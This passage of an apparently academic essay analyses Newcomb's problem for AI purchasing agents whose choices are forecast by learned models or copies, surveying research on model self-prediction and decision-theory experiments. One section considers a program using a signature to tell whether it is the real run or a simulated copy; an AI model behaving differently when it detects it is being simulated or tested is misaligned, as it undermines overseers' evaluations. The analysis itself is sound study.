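The same analysis covers policies that choose at random. Suppose that the company installs a policy that takes both boxes with probability t, and let f(t) be the resulting probability of the forecast "two boxes". The average payoff is then

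$1,000 × t + $1,000,000 × (1 − f(t))

If the supplier's model outputs whichever act is more common in the log, it will almost always forecast "one box" for a policy that takes both boxes 40 per cent of the time. That policy averages about $1,000,400, more than a program earns by always leaving the rebate. This advantage disappears under Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random.

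### Changing the act and changing the policy

An engineer can check the graph by changing one thing at a time. Changing the policy before logging starts can change the forecast, but replacing only the program's order after the supplier has sealed the voucher does not. The table lists two other changes.

| What the engineer changes | Monday's forecast | Tuesday's act |
|---|---|---|
| Only Tuesday's order | Stays the same | Changes |
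| The policy, on Monday night | Stays the same | May change |
| The policy, before the logging starts | May change | May change |
| Only the supplier's copy of the log, before training | May change | Stays the same |

The engineer can replace the program's orders in an experiment. The supplier seals a forecast for each of 1,000 further offers, and the engineer then tosses a coin to decide which order to send. The program's own choices would have matched about 90 per cent of the forecasts, but the coin's choices will match only about half, because nothing connects the coin to the model. If each act caused the matching forecast with probability 0.9, the coin's choices would also match about 90 per cent.

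Someone might object that only a genuine choice can affect the earlier forecast. The engineer can then leave the choice to the program and use the coin to decide which act earns an extra $2,000,000, announcing the bonus only after the supplier has sealed the voucher. A program whose goal is to make money will compare its options as usual and choose the act with the bonus, so its choices will again match only half of the forecasts. This is strong evidence against the backward-causation reading of the supplier's model. It doesn't count against Price's looser sense of "cause", which depends on what the agent should expect given its own evidence.

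The fixed-future reading does better, because the policy was in place on Monday. *The philosopher's paradox* uses this structure to argue for one-boxing without backward causation. A player's psychological make-up causes both the forecast and the choice, and Viger and his co-authors compare the process to a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit bad shots, because nobody can perform the first half of a good swing on its own. They conclude that a player should commit from the start to taking one box, and then follow through.

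The analogy is a good argument for having the right policy early, but a weaker one about Tuesday's choice. The golfer's plan to stop affects the ball only by changing the swing before impact, so if someone caught the club just after impact, the ball would fly as before. *The philosopher's paradox* similarly accepts that if the contestant falls ill and a friend whom nobody has examined takes her place, the friend should take both boxes. A policy that the company installs on Monday night is in much the same position, so even these one-boxers would let it take the rebate, at least if it shares nothing relevant with the policy it replaces.

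They also imagine that lifting the lid of the $1,000 box opens a trap door 99 times in 100, and the million falls through it. They suspect few two-boxers would then take the $1,000, and think Newcomb's problem is closer to this case than two-boxers admit. But CDT treats the trap door differently from the program's choice, because forcing a player to lift the lid would usually lose her the million, while forcing the program to take the rebate would not change the voucher.

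### A policy that has changed since training

Suppose the company updated the program after the supplier collected its log. The supplier's model has a 0.8 probability of predicting the act that the *old* policy would have chosen. The new policy has probability s of choosing the same act as the old one. Assume that the probability of each kind of mismatch is the same whichever act the old policy would have chosen, and that the two kinds are independent.

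The forecast can be right in two ways. The model may match the old policy's act while the new policy agrees with the old one, or the model may miss the old policy's act while the new policy departs from it. With only two acts, the two departures cancel out. The overall accuracy is therefore

0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6 × s

At s = 0.9, this is 0.74. If the old policy would have chosen each act equally often, the figure holds for one-boxing and two-boxing separately and can serve as R.

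| Probability that the new act equals the old (s) | Accuracy (R) | EDT's value for one-boxing | EDT's value for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | $740,000 | $261,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | $620,000 | $381,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0 | 0.20 | $200,000 | $801,000 |

EDT switches to two-boxing when s falls to about 0.501. CDT recommends two-boxing throughout.

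If the old policy strongly favoured one act, the forecast is much more accurate when the new policy chooses that act than when it chooses the other, and the overall accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose the old policy would have left the rebate for 90 per cent of such offers, with s still at 0.9. When the new policy leaves the rebate, the old one would almost always have done so too, and the forecast is right 79 per cent of the time. When the new policy takes both boxes, the old one would have left the rebate in half of the cases, and the forecast is right only 50 per cent of the time. The overall accuracy is still 0.74.

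This example also shows that the fixed-future reading does not explain the model's accuracy. If both policies are deterministic, Tuesday's act is as settled on Monday under the new policy as it would have been under the old one. Yet accuracy fell from 0.8 to 0.74, because the log came from a program that no longer exists. Accuracy here depends on how closely the present policy resembles the one that produced the log, and on how well the model learned that log. The supplier could recover some of the loss by retraining on newer entries.

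### Neal's prediction by category

Neal wants a predictor that someone could build today for human players. It sorts people into categories and looks up how often people in each category take one box. The categories need not cause anyone's choice, as long as the rate of one-boxing differs between them. He suggests defining them by combinations of facts, such as being born in North America, having taken a philosophy course, being under 180 cm tall and having a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres.

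In his simplest example, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. Overall, 15 per cent of people are one-boxers and 85 per cent are two-boxers. A predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each category is right about 73.3 per cent of one-boxers (0.11 / 0.15), all of them in the small category, and 89.4 per cent of two-boxers (0.76 / 0.85), all of them in the large category.

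The predictor has to randomise to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. If it forecasts "one box" for everyone in the small category and for a randomly chosen 13.9 per cent of people in the large one, it is correct for 77.0 per cent of each group, the highest equal accuracy it can reach. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

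A predictor may have to make odd forecasts to be equally accurate for both acts. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of people are in a category where 40 per cent take one box, and nobody outside it does. The predictor reaches an accuracy of 0.94 for both acts by forecasting "one box" for 94 per cent of that category, although most of its members take both boxes.

Collecting the data would require deceiving people, because they have to believe that they face a predictor of a given accuracy before anyone can count how they choose, and no such predictor exists yet. Neal imagines bribing people to say that the predictor was right about them, and repeating the exercise until the predictor can achieve the accuracy people are told it has. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar in 1992. They falsely told 40 participants that a program from MIT had analysed their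 earlier answers and forecast their choice in a small Newcomb problem, and 65 per cent took one box. The psychologists later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have been right about 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the psychologists tested the rule on the same 40 people they used to find it.

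Counting becomes impractical with many attributes, since twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million categories. Neal suggests fitting a statistical model that allows only pairwise interactions, which needs 231 parameters for the twenty attributes and the choice. The fitted model is already a learned predictor. The supplier's model similarly predicts the choices of one program, using the wording of an offer instead of a person's height and education.

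### What the agent may know about itself

Neal's condition, that nothing a participant knows should alter the accuracy she expects given each act, extends to how her deliberation is going. To see what happens when it fails, it helps to state EDT's rule without assuming that the two accuracies are equal. If R₁ is the accuracy given one-boxing and R₂ the accuracy given two-boxing, EDT recommends one-boxing when

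R₁ + R₂ > 1.001

The philosophy student in *The philosopher's paradox* fails the condition, since she can tell before choosing that the opaque box is probably empty. Cassandra, the oracle in the story, is right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose that Cassandra forecasts "two boxes" for 99 philosophy students in 100, and that the student knows this. The student should then expect the forecast to be right with probability 0.01 if she takes one box and 0.99 if she takes both. These probabilities add up to 1, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

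Neal tries to fix the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just started her degree and doesn't know what philosophers think about the problem. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what the others choose, and so of the forecast. But she may think her background makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students while having no skill at predicting former intelligence officers.

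To find out how much such knowledge matters, Neal calculates the probability a participant should assign to the prediction being correct when the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7. If she doesn't know her own category, the probability is exactly 0.7 for either act. It is also 0.7 if she knows her category, provided the categories are equally large and she has the same beliefs about each. If she knows that her category contains 80 per cent of people, it is about 0.72, and if it contains the other 20 per cent, about 0.63. It can fall to 0.56 if she knows she has a trait that the predictor ignores and that only a fifth of people share. All of these probabilities are high enough for EDT to recommend one box.

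With stronger prior beliefs, the two accuracies can differ. In Neal's most lopsided example, a participant should expect an accuracy of 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both. His condition clearly fails, but the accuracies sum to 1.056, so EDT still recommends one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $769,000 against $714,000 for two-boxing. EDT and CDT can therefore still disagree when the condition fails.

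EDT does not always recommend taking one box when the predictor is accurate. Suppose half of the participants decide to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but cannot forecast the random draws, so its accuracy is 0.8. A participant who has just settled on a probability of 0.8 can infer that the forecast is "one box", whatever her draw turns out to be. EDT then agrees with CDT that taking both boxes is better.

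An update can have the same effect. Suppose that, according to the program's release notes, the new version reverses the old one's choices on rebate offers. The program should then expect an accuracy of 0.2 for Tuesday, even if the average over all kinds of offer is 0.74. Taking the voucher alone would be a sign that the old version would have taken both, and that the voucher is probably empty.

### Neal's argument for two-boxing and the evidentialist reply

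Neal thinks that two-boxing is clearly right when the predictor works from categories, and he tries to persuade one-boxers by starting from the smoking case, where they already agree with him. In his version, a lesion replaces the gene. The usual evidentialist answer relies on the smoker's desires, so Neal gives everyone the same desire and beliefs, and supposes that the lesion instead inclines people towards a decision rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT. The choice is then the only sign of the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, but Neal would still smoke.

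Ahmed thinks no realistic lesion could work this way, because it would also have to promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. Neal answers that we can imagine a world in which everyone has heard of it. Neal's version more closely resembles the case of a learned predictor, because the supplier's log also records the effects of whatever rule the program follows.

He then considers a predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose the supplier handles a batch of 100 companies' programs and fills either all of their vouchers or none, depending on what most programs of that kind do. Each program knows that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of its batch will take one box, and initially considers the two equally likely. A program that considers itself typical assigns probability 0.8 to its choice matching the majority's, so EDT recommends taking one box.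 The table shows the outcomes for one batch of each kind.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Batch A, vouchers full | 80 programs get $1,000,000 | 20 programs get $1,001,000 |
| Batch B, vouchers empty | 20 programs get $0 | 80 programs get $1,000 |
| Average over both batches | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Within each batch, the two-boxers are $1,000 richer. Neal concludes that the usual taunt against two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", fails here, because if anyone in a batch gets the million, everyone does. An evidentialist can reply that a program doesn't know which batch it is in, and that over both batches the one-boxers do far better, as the bottom row shows. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. In medical data, statisticians usually ask whether the treatment affects which group a patient belongs to. A program's choice doesn't move it from Batch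 B to Batch A, which is why CDT uses the rows for the separate batches.

In the standard problem, the shared causes are harder to list. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and family ties. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it has seen the church membership lists, the library's records or the bowling scores. You can't work out which of these differences connects your choice with the forecast. But Neal says that you would take both boxes if you knew the connection, whatever it was, so you should take both without knowing it.

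Ahmed rejects this last step in a passage that Neal quotes. The agent's act is a symptom of what is in the box only until the agent learns the facts that determine the forecast. For an evidentialist, the decisions before and after learning those facts are different, and it can be rational to take one box in the first and both in the second. Ahmed says it begs the question against EDT to assume that the change matters only if the agent also learns something new about what its act causes.

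The reply is consistent, but it can lead an EDT program to refuse to look at the forecast even when looking is free, and to pay to avoid being told. Suppose that the purchasing agent can learn Monday's forecast before it chooses, that half of all forecasts are "one box", and that asking is no evidence of which forecast was made. It would take both boxes after learning the forecast, so EDT values asking at 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. Choosing the voucher alone without asking is worth $900,000 at R = 0.9. Neal says that in his smoking case an EDT agent would pay to learn whether it has the lesion, and would then smoke whatever the answer, but the same arithmetic suggests that it would prefer not to know.

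A two-boxer will find this refusal absurd, but an evidentialist can say that the information is harmful because the program's expected payoff is lower with it than without it.

### How well models predict other models

By 2024, researchers could train one language model to predict another, though not very well. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number or favour a short-term option. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Many of these questions had more than two possible answers, so 49.4 per cent is not comparable to an R of 0.494.

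Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B, using as many examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama itself had received. Llama's predictions of itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. They took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal state that an outside observer lacks. They also changed a model's behaviour through further training, without teaching it anything about the change, and reported that it still predicted itself accurately. The predictions of a supplier's model trained on the old log would not reflect such a change.

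Others soon questioned this explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict better than another because the two differ in their training data or built-in biases. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, so similarity could account for its whole advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

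The later experiments had mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models explained their own internal procedures better than other models did, including more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped a predictor more than an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer. But when *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about themselves and about each other, the outsider did as well as the model itself in both cases. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model over an outsider.

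*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) comes closest to comparing the purchasing agent with its supplier, because it gives a model and an outside analyst the same record. Models read a history of their own measured behaviour and predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same histories. Models did no better with their own history than with another model's. Even when they saw the exact test questions, their self-predictions reached only 0.24, less than a third of the maximum that measurement noise allows.

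These are correlations between rates of behaviour, so they don't directly give an accuracy for single choices. As a rough guide, if forecasts and acts had a correlation of 0.28, with both acts equally common and equally predictable, R would be 0.64. EDT would then value one-boxing at $640,000 and two-boxing at $361,000, so even a mediocre predictor can make EDT and CDT disagree. The results also bear on Neal's condition, which he thinks private knowledge threatens most. If a program can't predict itself any better than an outsider with the same log can, it has less reason to disregard the supplier's measured accuracy.

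The experiment closest to the supplier's task is on bargaining. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) predicted whether an unfamiliar agent would accept an offer. They trained their predictor on about 64,000 games among 13 agents, each built on a different language model. They then tested it on 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition, giving it a few of each agent's earlier games but never the agent's prompt or code. All its information about the agent's policy therefore came from the agent's behaviour, as it does in the supplier's log.

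The predictor combined the state of the game and the text of the negotiation with the internal activity of a small language model that had read both. It did better than large language models that received the same earlier games and predicted the decision directly. With 16 earlier games per agent, adding the small model's internal activity raised the predictor's score by about four points. The score measures how reliably a predictor ranks offers the agent accepts above offers it rejects, and guessing scores 50. Any predictor that scores clearly above 50 has a cut-off at which R₁ + R₂ exceeds 1.001. The experiment shows that the supplier's method is feasible, but it doesn't show how accurate the method would be on Tuesday's offer, because nobody in these games faced a box whose contents depended on the forecast.

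A predictor can also start from more than behaviour. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models to forecast what a reasoning model would do from a single record of its reasoning. Their forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same record, at a small fraction of the cost. They had to start with the target model's own parameters and train all of them to get strong performance. A supplier that did this would add an arrow to the graph directly from the program's parameters to the predictor's. Replacing Tuesday's order would still not change the forecast, but the predictor would now contain a modified copy of the agent.

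## Forecasts made by running the agent's own policy

A supplier with an unmodified copy of the purchasing agent could forecast its order without training a model. On Monday it could give the copy the text of Tuesday's offer, see which order the copy sends, and fill the voucher to match. If the program is deterministic and gets exactly the same input both times, the forecast will always be right. As with a trained model, Tuesday's choice doesn't cause the forecast.

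A fitted model forecasts the program's response to the offer from patterns in the log, whereas the copy compares the two options just as the program will on Tuesday. The copy can therefore forecast the response to an offer unlike any in the log. If the company updates the program on Monday morning, a copy made that afternoon includes the update. The fitted model may forecast incorrectly in both cases.

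A very accurate learned predictor can share part of the program's computation without containing a copy of the program. Suppose the program adds up forty discounts in each offer and leaves the rebate when the total is high enough. A model could reach R = 0.9 by learning which kinds of offer tend to have high totals. To be right 9,999 times in 10,000, even when a single digit decides the outcome, it would have to learn the addition or something equivalent. But high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model shares the program's computation. If the program leaves the rebate whenever the offer is shorter than 500 words, a model that only counts words will almost never be wrong about either act.

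### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal argues that predicting human choices with an accuracy such as 0.9999 would require simulating the person's thoughts. Statistical patterns in data on earlier participants would help little, because a detailed description of one person's brain is too unlike that data. The choice may also depend on whether a particular memory surfaces, or whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Before filling the boxes, the predictor would have to measure the person's brain and body, then simulate the person and the room faster than real time.

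If the simulation has the same kind of thoughts and experiences as the person, someone facing the boxes cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulation. Lewis suggested in 1979 that one could predict his choice by making a replica of him and watching what it did. Neal finds it strange that writers who discussed such predictors did not notice that the chooser might be the replica.

The simulation's choice determines what goes into the real opaque box. Assume that the chooser, who may be either the simulation or the real person, wants the real person to get as much money as possible. The table shows what the real person receives.

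| Chooser's act | Chooser is real, simulation one-boxed | Chooser is real, simulation two-boxed | Chooser is simulated, real person one-boxes | Chooser is simulated, real person two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 if the chooser is real, and one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation. Neither act dominates, so CDT has to weight the two differences. Let s be the chooser's probability of being the simulation:

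U(one box) − U(two boxes) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

One-boxing wins when 1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), or when s exceeds 1/1,001 (about 0.001). With one simulation and one real person, Neal sets s at one half, which makes one-boxing worth $499,500 more. This calculation does not involve R. EDT also favours one-boxing, by $999,000 × R, because it includes the chance that the other chooser will act the same way.

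Neal uses this result against EDT. One-boxing seems most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, but if only a simulation could be that accurate, CDT also recommends one-boxing in that case. The argument is persuasive when applied to people whose thoughts vary unpredictably, but less so for programs. The program that decides based on the length of the offer is almost perfectly predictable without simulation. If it doesn't know its own rule, EDT and CDT still disagree about what it should do.

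The argument also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. Someone might object that the simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing, so anyone who knows they have experiences could rule out being the simulation. Neal accepts this consequence, and would treat a zombie simulation like a predictor that sorts people into categories. But the low threshold weakens the objection. A chooser who gives functionalism only a 1 per cent probability, and would consider both identities equally likely if it were true, has s = 0.005, five times the threshold for CDT.

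The assumption that a simulation cares what the real person receives is harder to defend, because a simulation that expects to be switched off soon may not care. An indifferent chooser should decide as if it were real, since its choice makes no difference to it if it is a simulation, and CDT then recommends two-boxing. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who cannot rule out being the real person. He even doubts that it is coherent, since people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. Two-boxers can reply that caring about one's own future does not commit anyone to caring about another being with the same memories.

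Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and Neal expects that some people would choose differently from even a very good simulation of them. A chooser who might be the simulation also cannot be sure that the boxes have already been filled. Neal accepts that the case may therefore not be a Newcomb problem, but if so, he thinks no Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor is possible.

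A program on an ordinary digital computer is easy to copy. Neal mentions this case but sets it aside, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or one. The purchasing agent may not need to settle that question. If its goal is to increase the company's balance, a full voucher serves that goal for Monday's copy just as it does for Tuesday's program. If its goal is to maximise whatever the current run receives, Monday's copy gains nothing by leaving the rebate, and CDT recommends two-boxing.

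CDT's recommendation also depends on what the program can find out. Suppose Tuesday's offer carries a digital signature that the supplier cannot produce until Tuesday. A program that checks the signature knows it is the real run, so s is zero and CDT recommends two-boxing. But Monday's copy did not see the signature and may have chosen differently, so the forecast is no longer certain to be right. To make the forecast reliable for a program that looks for such clues, the supplier has to hide them, which leaves the program unsure which run it is.

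### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run three and go with the majority. Neal considers what happens if the real person and all three simulations choose at random, each one-boxing with probability p. The majority one-boxes with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real person's expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. This is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, where it exceeds $1,000,000 by eight cents.

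The gain is tiny, but it counts against one popular defence of one-boxing, which treats all the runs as a single agent that must make the same choice. A lone simulation that two-boxes does no harm, because the other two outvote it. If the real person is the one who two-boxes, the extra $1,000 is free. The choosers can reach the same value of p themselves. Each has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000, and a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, whose vote matters only if the other two split. The expected cost and benefit of one-boxing balance when

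1/4 × $1,000 = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

The solution near 1 is again p ≈ 0.99983. EDT and CDT agree here because Neal assumes that the chooser already knows p and learns nothing more about the other runs from its own random draw.

### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) justifies one-boxing without supposing that the agent might be a simulation. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best result. If the predictor uses the same function, the forecast changes along with the choice in the scenarios the agent imagines.

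Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. They say that the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. A CDT agent imagines changing its act and whatever the act causes, while an FDT agent imagines changing the function's output and everything that subjunctively depends on it, including past events.

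FDT differs from EDT in the smoking case. The lesion doesn't compute anything about the smoker's decision, so the FDT agent imagines the same risk of cancer whether it smokes or not, and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by asking what a CDT agent would commit itself to in advance. It would bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes a forecast, but would see no point in binding itself not to smoke. A two-boxer can accept both answers, since a commitment made before the forecast influences it.

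With an exact copy, FDT clearly recommends one-boxing, because Monday's forecast and Tuesday's order are outputs of one function on one input. FDT and Neal's argument give different answers in some cases with exact copies. Suppose two psychological twins each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. Each twin cares only about her own money, and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the other does, even if she is unsure which twin she is. CDT therefore recommends defecting. FDT recommends cooperating, because the function's output determines both choices.

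The case is harder when the forecast comes from a trained model that is only similar to the agent. Let f₁ be the probability that the model forecasts one-boxing if the program's function were to output one-boxing, and f₂ the probability of the same forecast if the function were to output two-boxing. FDT recommends one-boxing when f₁ − f₂ exceeds 0.001. For an exact copy, the difference is 1. With R = 0.9, the difference is 0.8 if the match comes entirely from subjunctive dependence, and zero if it is only a correlation, as in the lesion case.

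Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which suggests that the program should leave the rebate. But the supplier's model learned from the function's outputs on earlier offers. If we imagine changing only the output for Tuesday's exact text, the log and the forecast stay the same, f₁ equals f₂, and FDT recommends taking both. If we imagine that the program reasons differently about all such offers, the log changes, and the forecast probably does too. FDT's advice depends on which of these we imagine, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for choosing.

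*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler model of partial similarity. An agent thinking of switching to another strategy assumes that its co-player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. At b = 0 this is the standard game-theoretic assumption that players act independently, and at b = 1 the players are exact copies. With the twins' payoffs, neither player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation as long as b is at least 0.001, but the agent still needs a way to estimate b.

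The underlying difficulty is that a function's output is a matter of logic. If the program's function outputs one-boxing on Tuesday's offer, it cannot output two-boxing on that offer, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot be 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such impossible suppositions FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They consider the problem technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

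*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly such reasoning can go wrong. Its example is an agent that can take $5 or $10 and looks for a proof about what each choice would bring. If it proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing, it takes the $5, which makes "I take the $10" false. In standard logic a false statement implies anything, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Löb's theorem implies that an agent that searches for long enough will find this proof and take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant list reasoning about impossible choices as an open problem. They also leave open whether an agent should think of itself as controlling its copies, since that depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

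Causal decision theorists can also repeat Lewis's complaint that the game rewards the irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, however the agent decides, so anyone who predictably takes one box can have the million. The complaint is stronger when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. FDT tells an agent who sees the million to leave the $1,000, while CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take everything almost always find the million missing. A two-boxer can again accept that a disposition to leave the $1,000 is worth having in advance, and still take the $1,000 after seeing the million.

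### One language model, run twice

Suppose the purchasing agent is a language model, and the supplier's forecast is the answer the same model gives to the same prompt on Monday. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. With deterministic decoding, the software always picks the most probable piece, so the two runs give the same answer if the hardware does the arithmetic identically. With random sampling, each run draws separately, so the answers can differ.

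Suppose the model knows that it is the Tuesday run and that it one-boxes with probability p. Its own answer is then no evidence about Monday's, just as one toss of a coin with a known bias is no evidence about another. The forecast is right with probability p if the model one-boxes and 1 − p if it two-boxes. These add up to 1, just short of the 1.001 that EDT requires for one-boxing, so EDT recommends two-boxing even if p is 0.99.

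If the model is uncertain about p, its own answer is evidence about p and therefore about Monday's answer. The table includes a model that assigns equal probability to p = 0.9 and p = 0.1.

| How the two runs choose | Probability that Monday's run one-boxed, if Tuesday's one-boxes | The same, if Tuesday's two-boxes | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic decoding | 1 | 0 | One-boxing |
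| Sampling, p known to be 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Two-boxing |
| Sampling, p either 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | One-boxing |

The effect of not knowing p fades as the model gathers evidence. Neal works through a similar case of two embezzlers with the same payoffs as the twins. Once an embezzler knows as much as if she had seen about 1,000 similar people, half of whom cooperated, her own choice shifts her estimate too little for EDT to recommend cooperating. By the same arithmetic, a language model that had seen 1,000 of its own earlier answers, split evenly between the two options, should take both boxes under EDT.

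All this assumes the model knows which run it is. If it can't tell, and cares about the company's balance in either case, EDT and CDT both favour one-boxing by $499,500 at any known p. For FDT, the two runs share the function that produces p. Raising p makes both a full voucher and a forgone rebate more likely, and the expected payoff, p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, is highest when p is 1.

The independence of sampled runs can affect training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 played a game like the twins' against copies of itself. The experimenters drew 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the others, and reinforced the answers that beat the group's average. Within a group, a defecting answer always scored more than a point higher than a cooperating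 one, although each answer would have scored one point if all had cooperated and zero if all had defected. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. The experiment shows that such an effect is possible in an environment built to produce it with few resources, but not how strong it would be in ordinary training.

### What language models choose

Current language models mostly one-box on Newcomb's problem. An informal test from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, put the problem to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven chose one box. The AI company Opper later got the same answer from all six models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Neither test gives much evidence about how stable the answers are, and the models were trained on a great deal of human writing about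 the problem.

The informal test also replaced the million with $1,001, which raises EDT's threshold for one-boxing to R > 0.9995. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated the expected payoffs for a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, got about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, and still took one, so it was not applying EDT. The models that answered the smoking question all chose to smoke. Together with one-boxing, this fits FDT, but it also fits an EDT agent that already knows how much it wants to smoke.

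When the experimenters who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each named FDT 100 times out of 100. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions from Redwood Research, is a more systematic measure. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 of its questions have objectively correct answers and another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. Kundu and colleagues quote a finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models held attitudes more favourable to EDT. Cooper cautions that some attitude questions ask whether the model agrees with particular arguments, and that including them probably makes Opus 4.7 look less favourable to EDT than it is.

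These questions are about idealised predictors, but Kundu and colleagues tested something closer to the merely similar model. They told nine language models how similar they were to their co-player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to reason that it could not control the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of its answers at a score of 80, but never at higher scores. The percentages are rough because each model gave only ten answers at each score.

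The cooperating models usually presented cooperation as the best way to increase their own payoff. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, which is how an EDT agent would use it if it were accurate. But the models largely ignored where the score came from. Some cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores they were told were random noise.

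## What changes when the agent predicts its own choice

Like the supplier, the purchasing agent can forecast Tuesday's purchase, and it may consult its self-model while it is still comparing the voucher with the rebate. People also predict their own choices while making them. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons a person uses. You predict that you will lose a game from evidence, such as your opponent's skill, but you decide to lose it for whatever reasons you think count in favour of losing.

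### Can a deliberating agent give its own acts probabilities?

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a thesis he shares with Wolfgang Spohn. In its weak version, an agent choosing among several options must treat each as a serious possibility, so it cannot already be certain which one it will take. In its strong version, the agent should not assign the options any probabilities.

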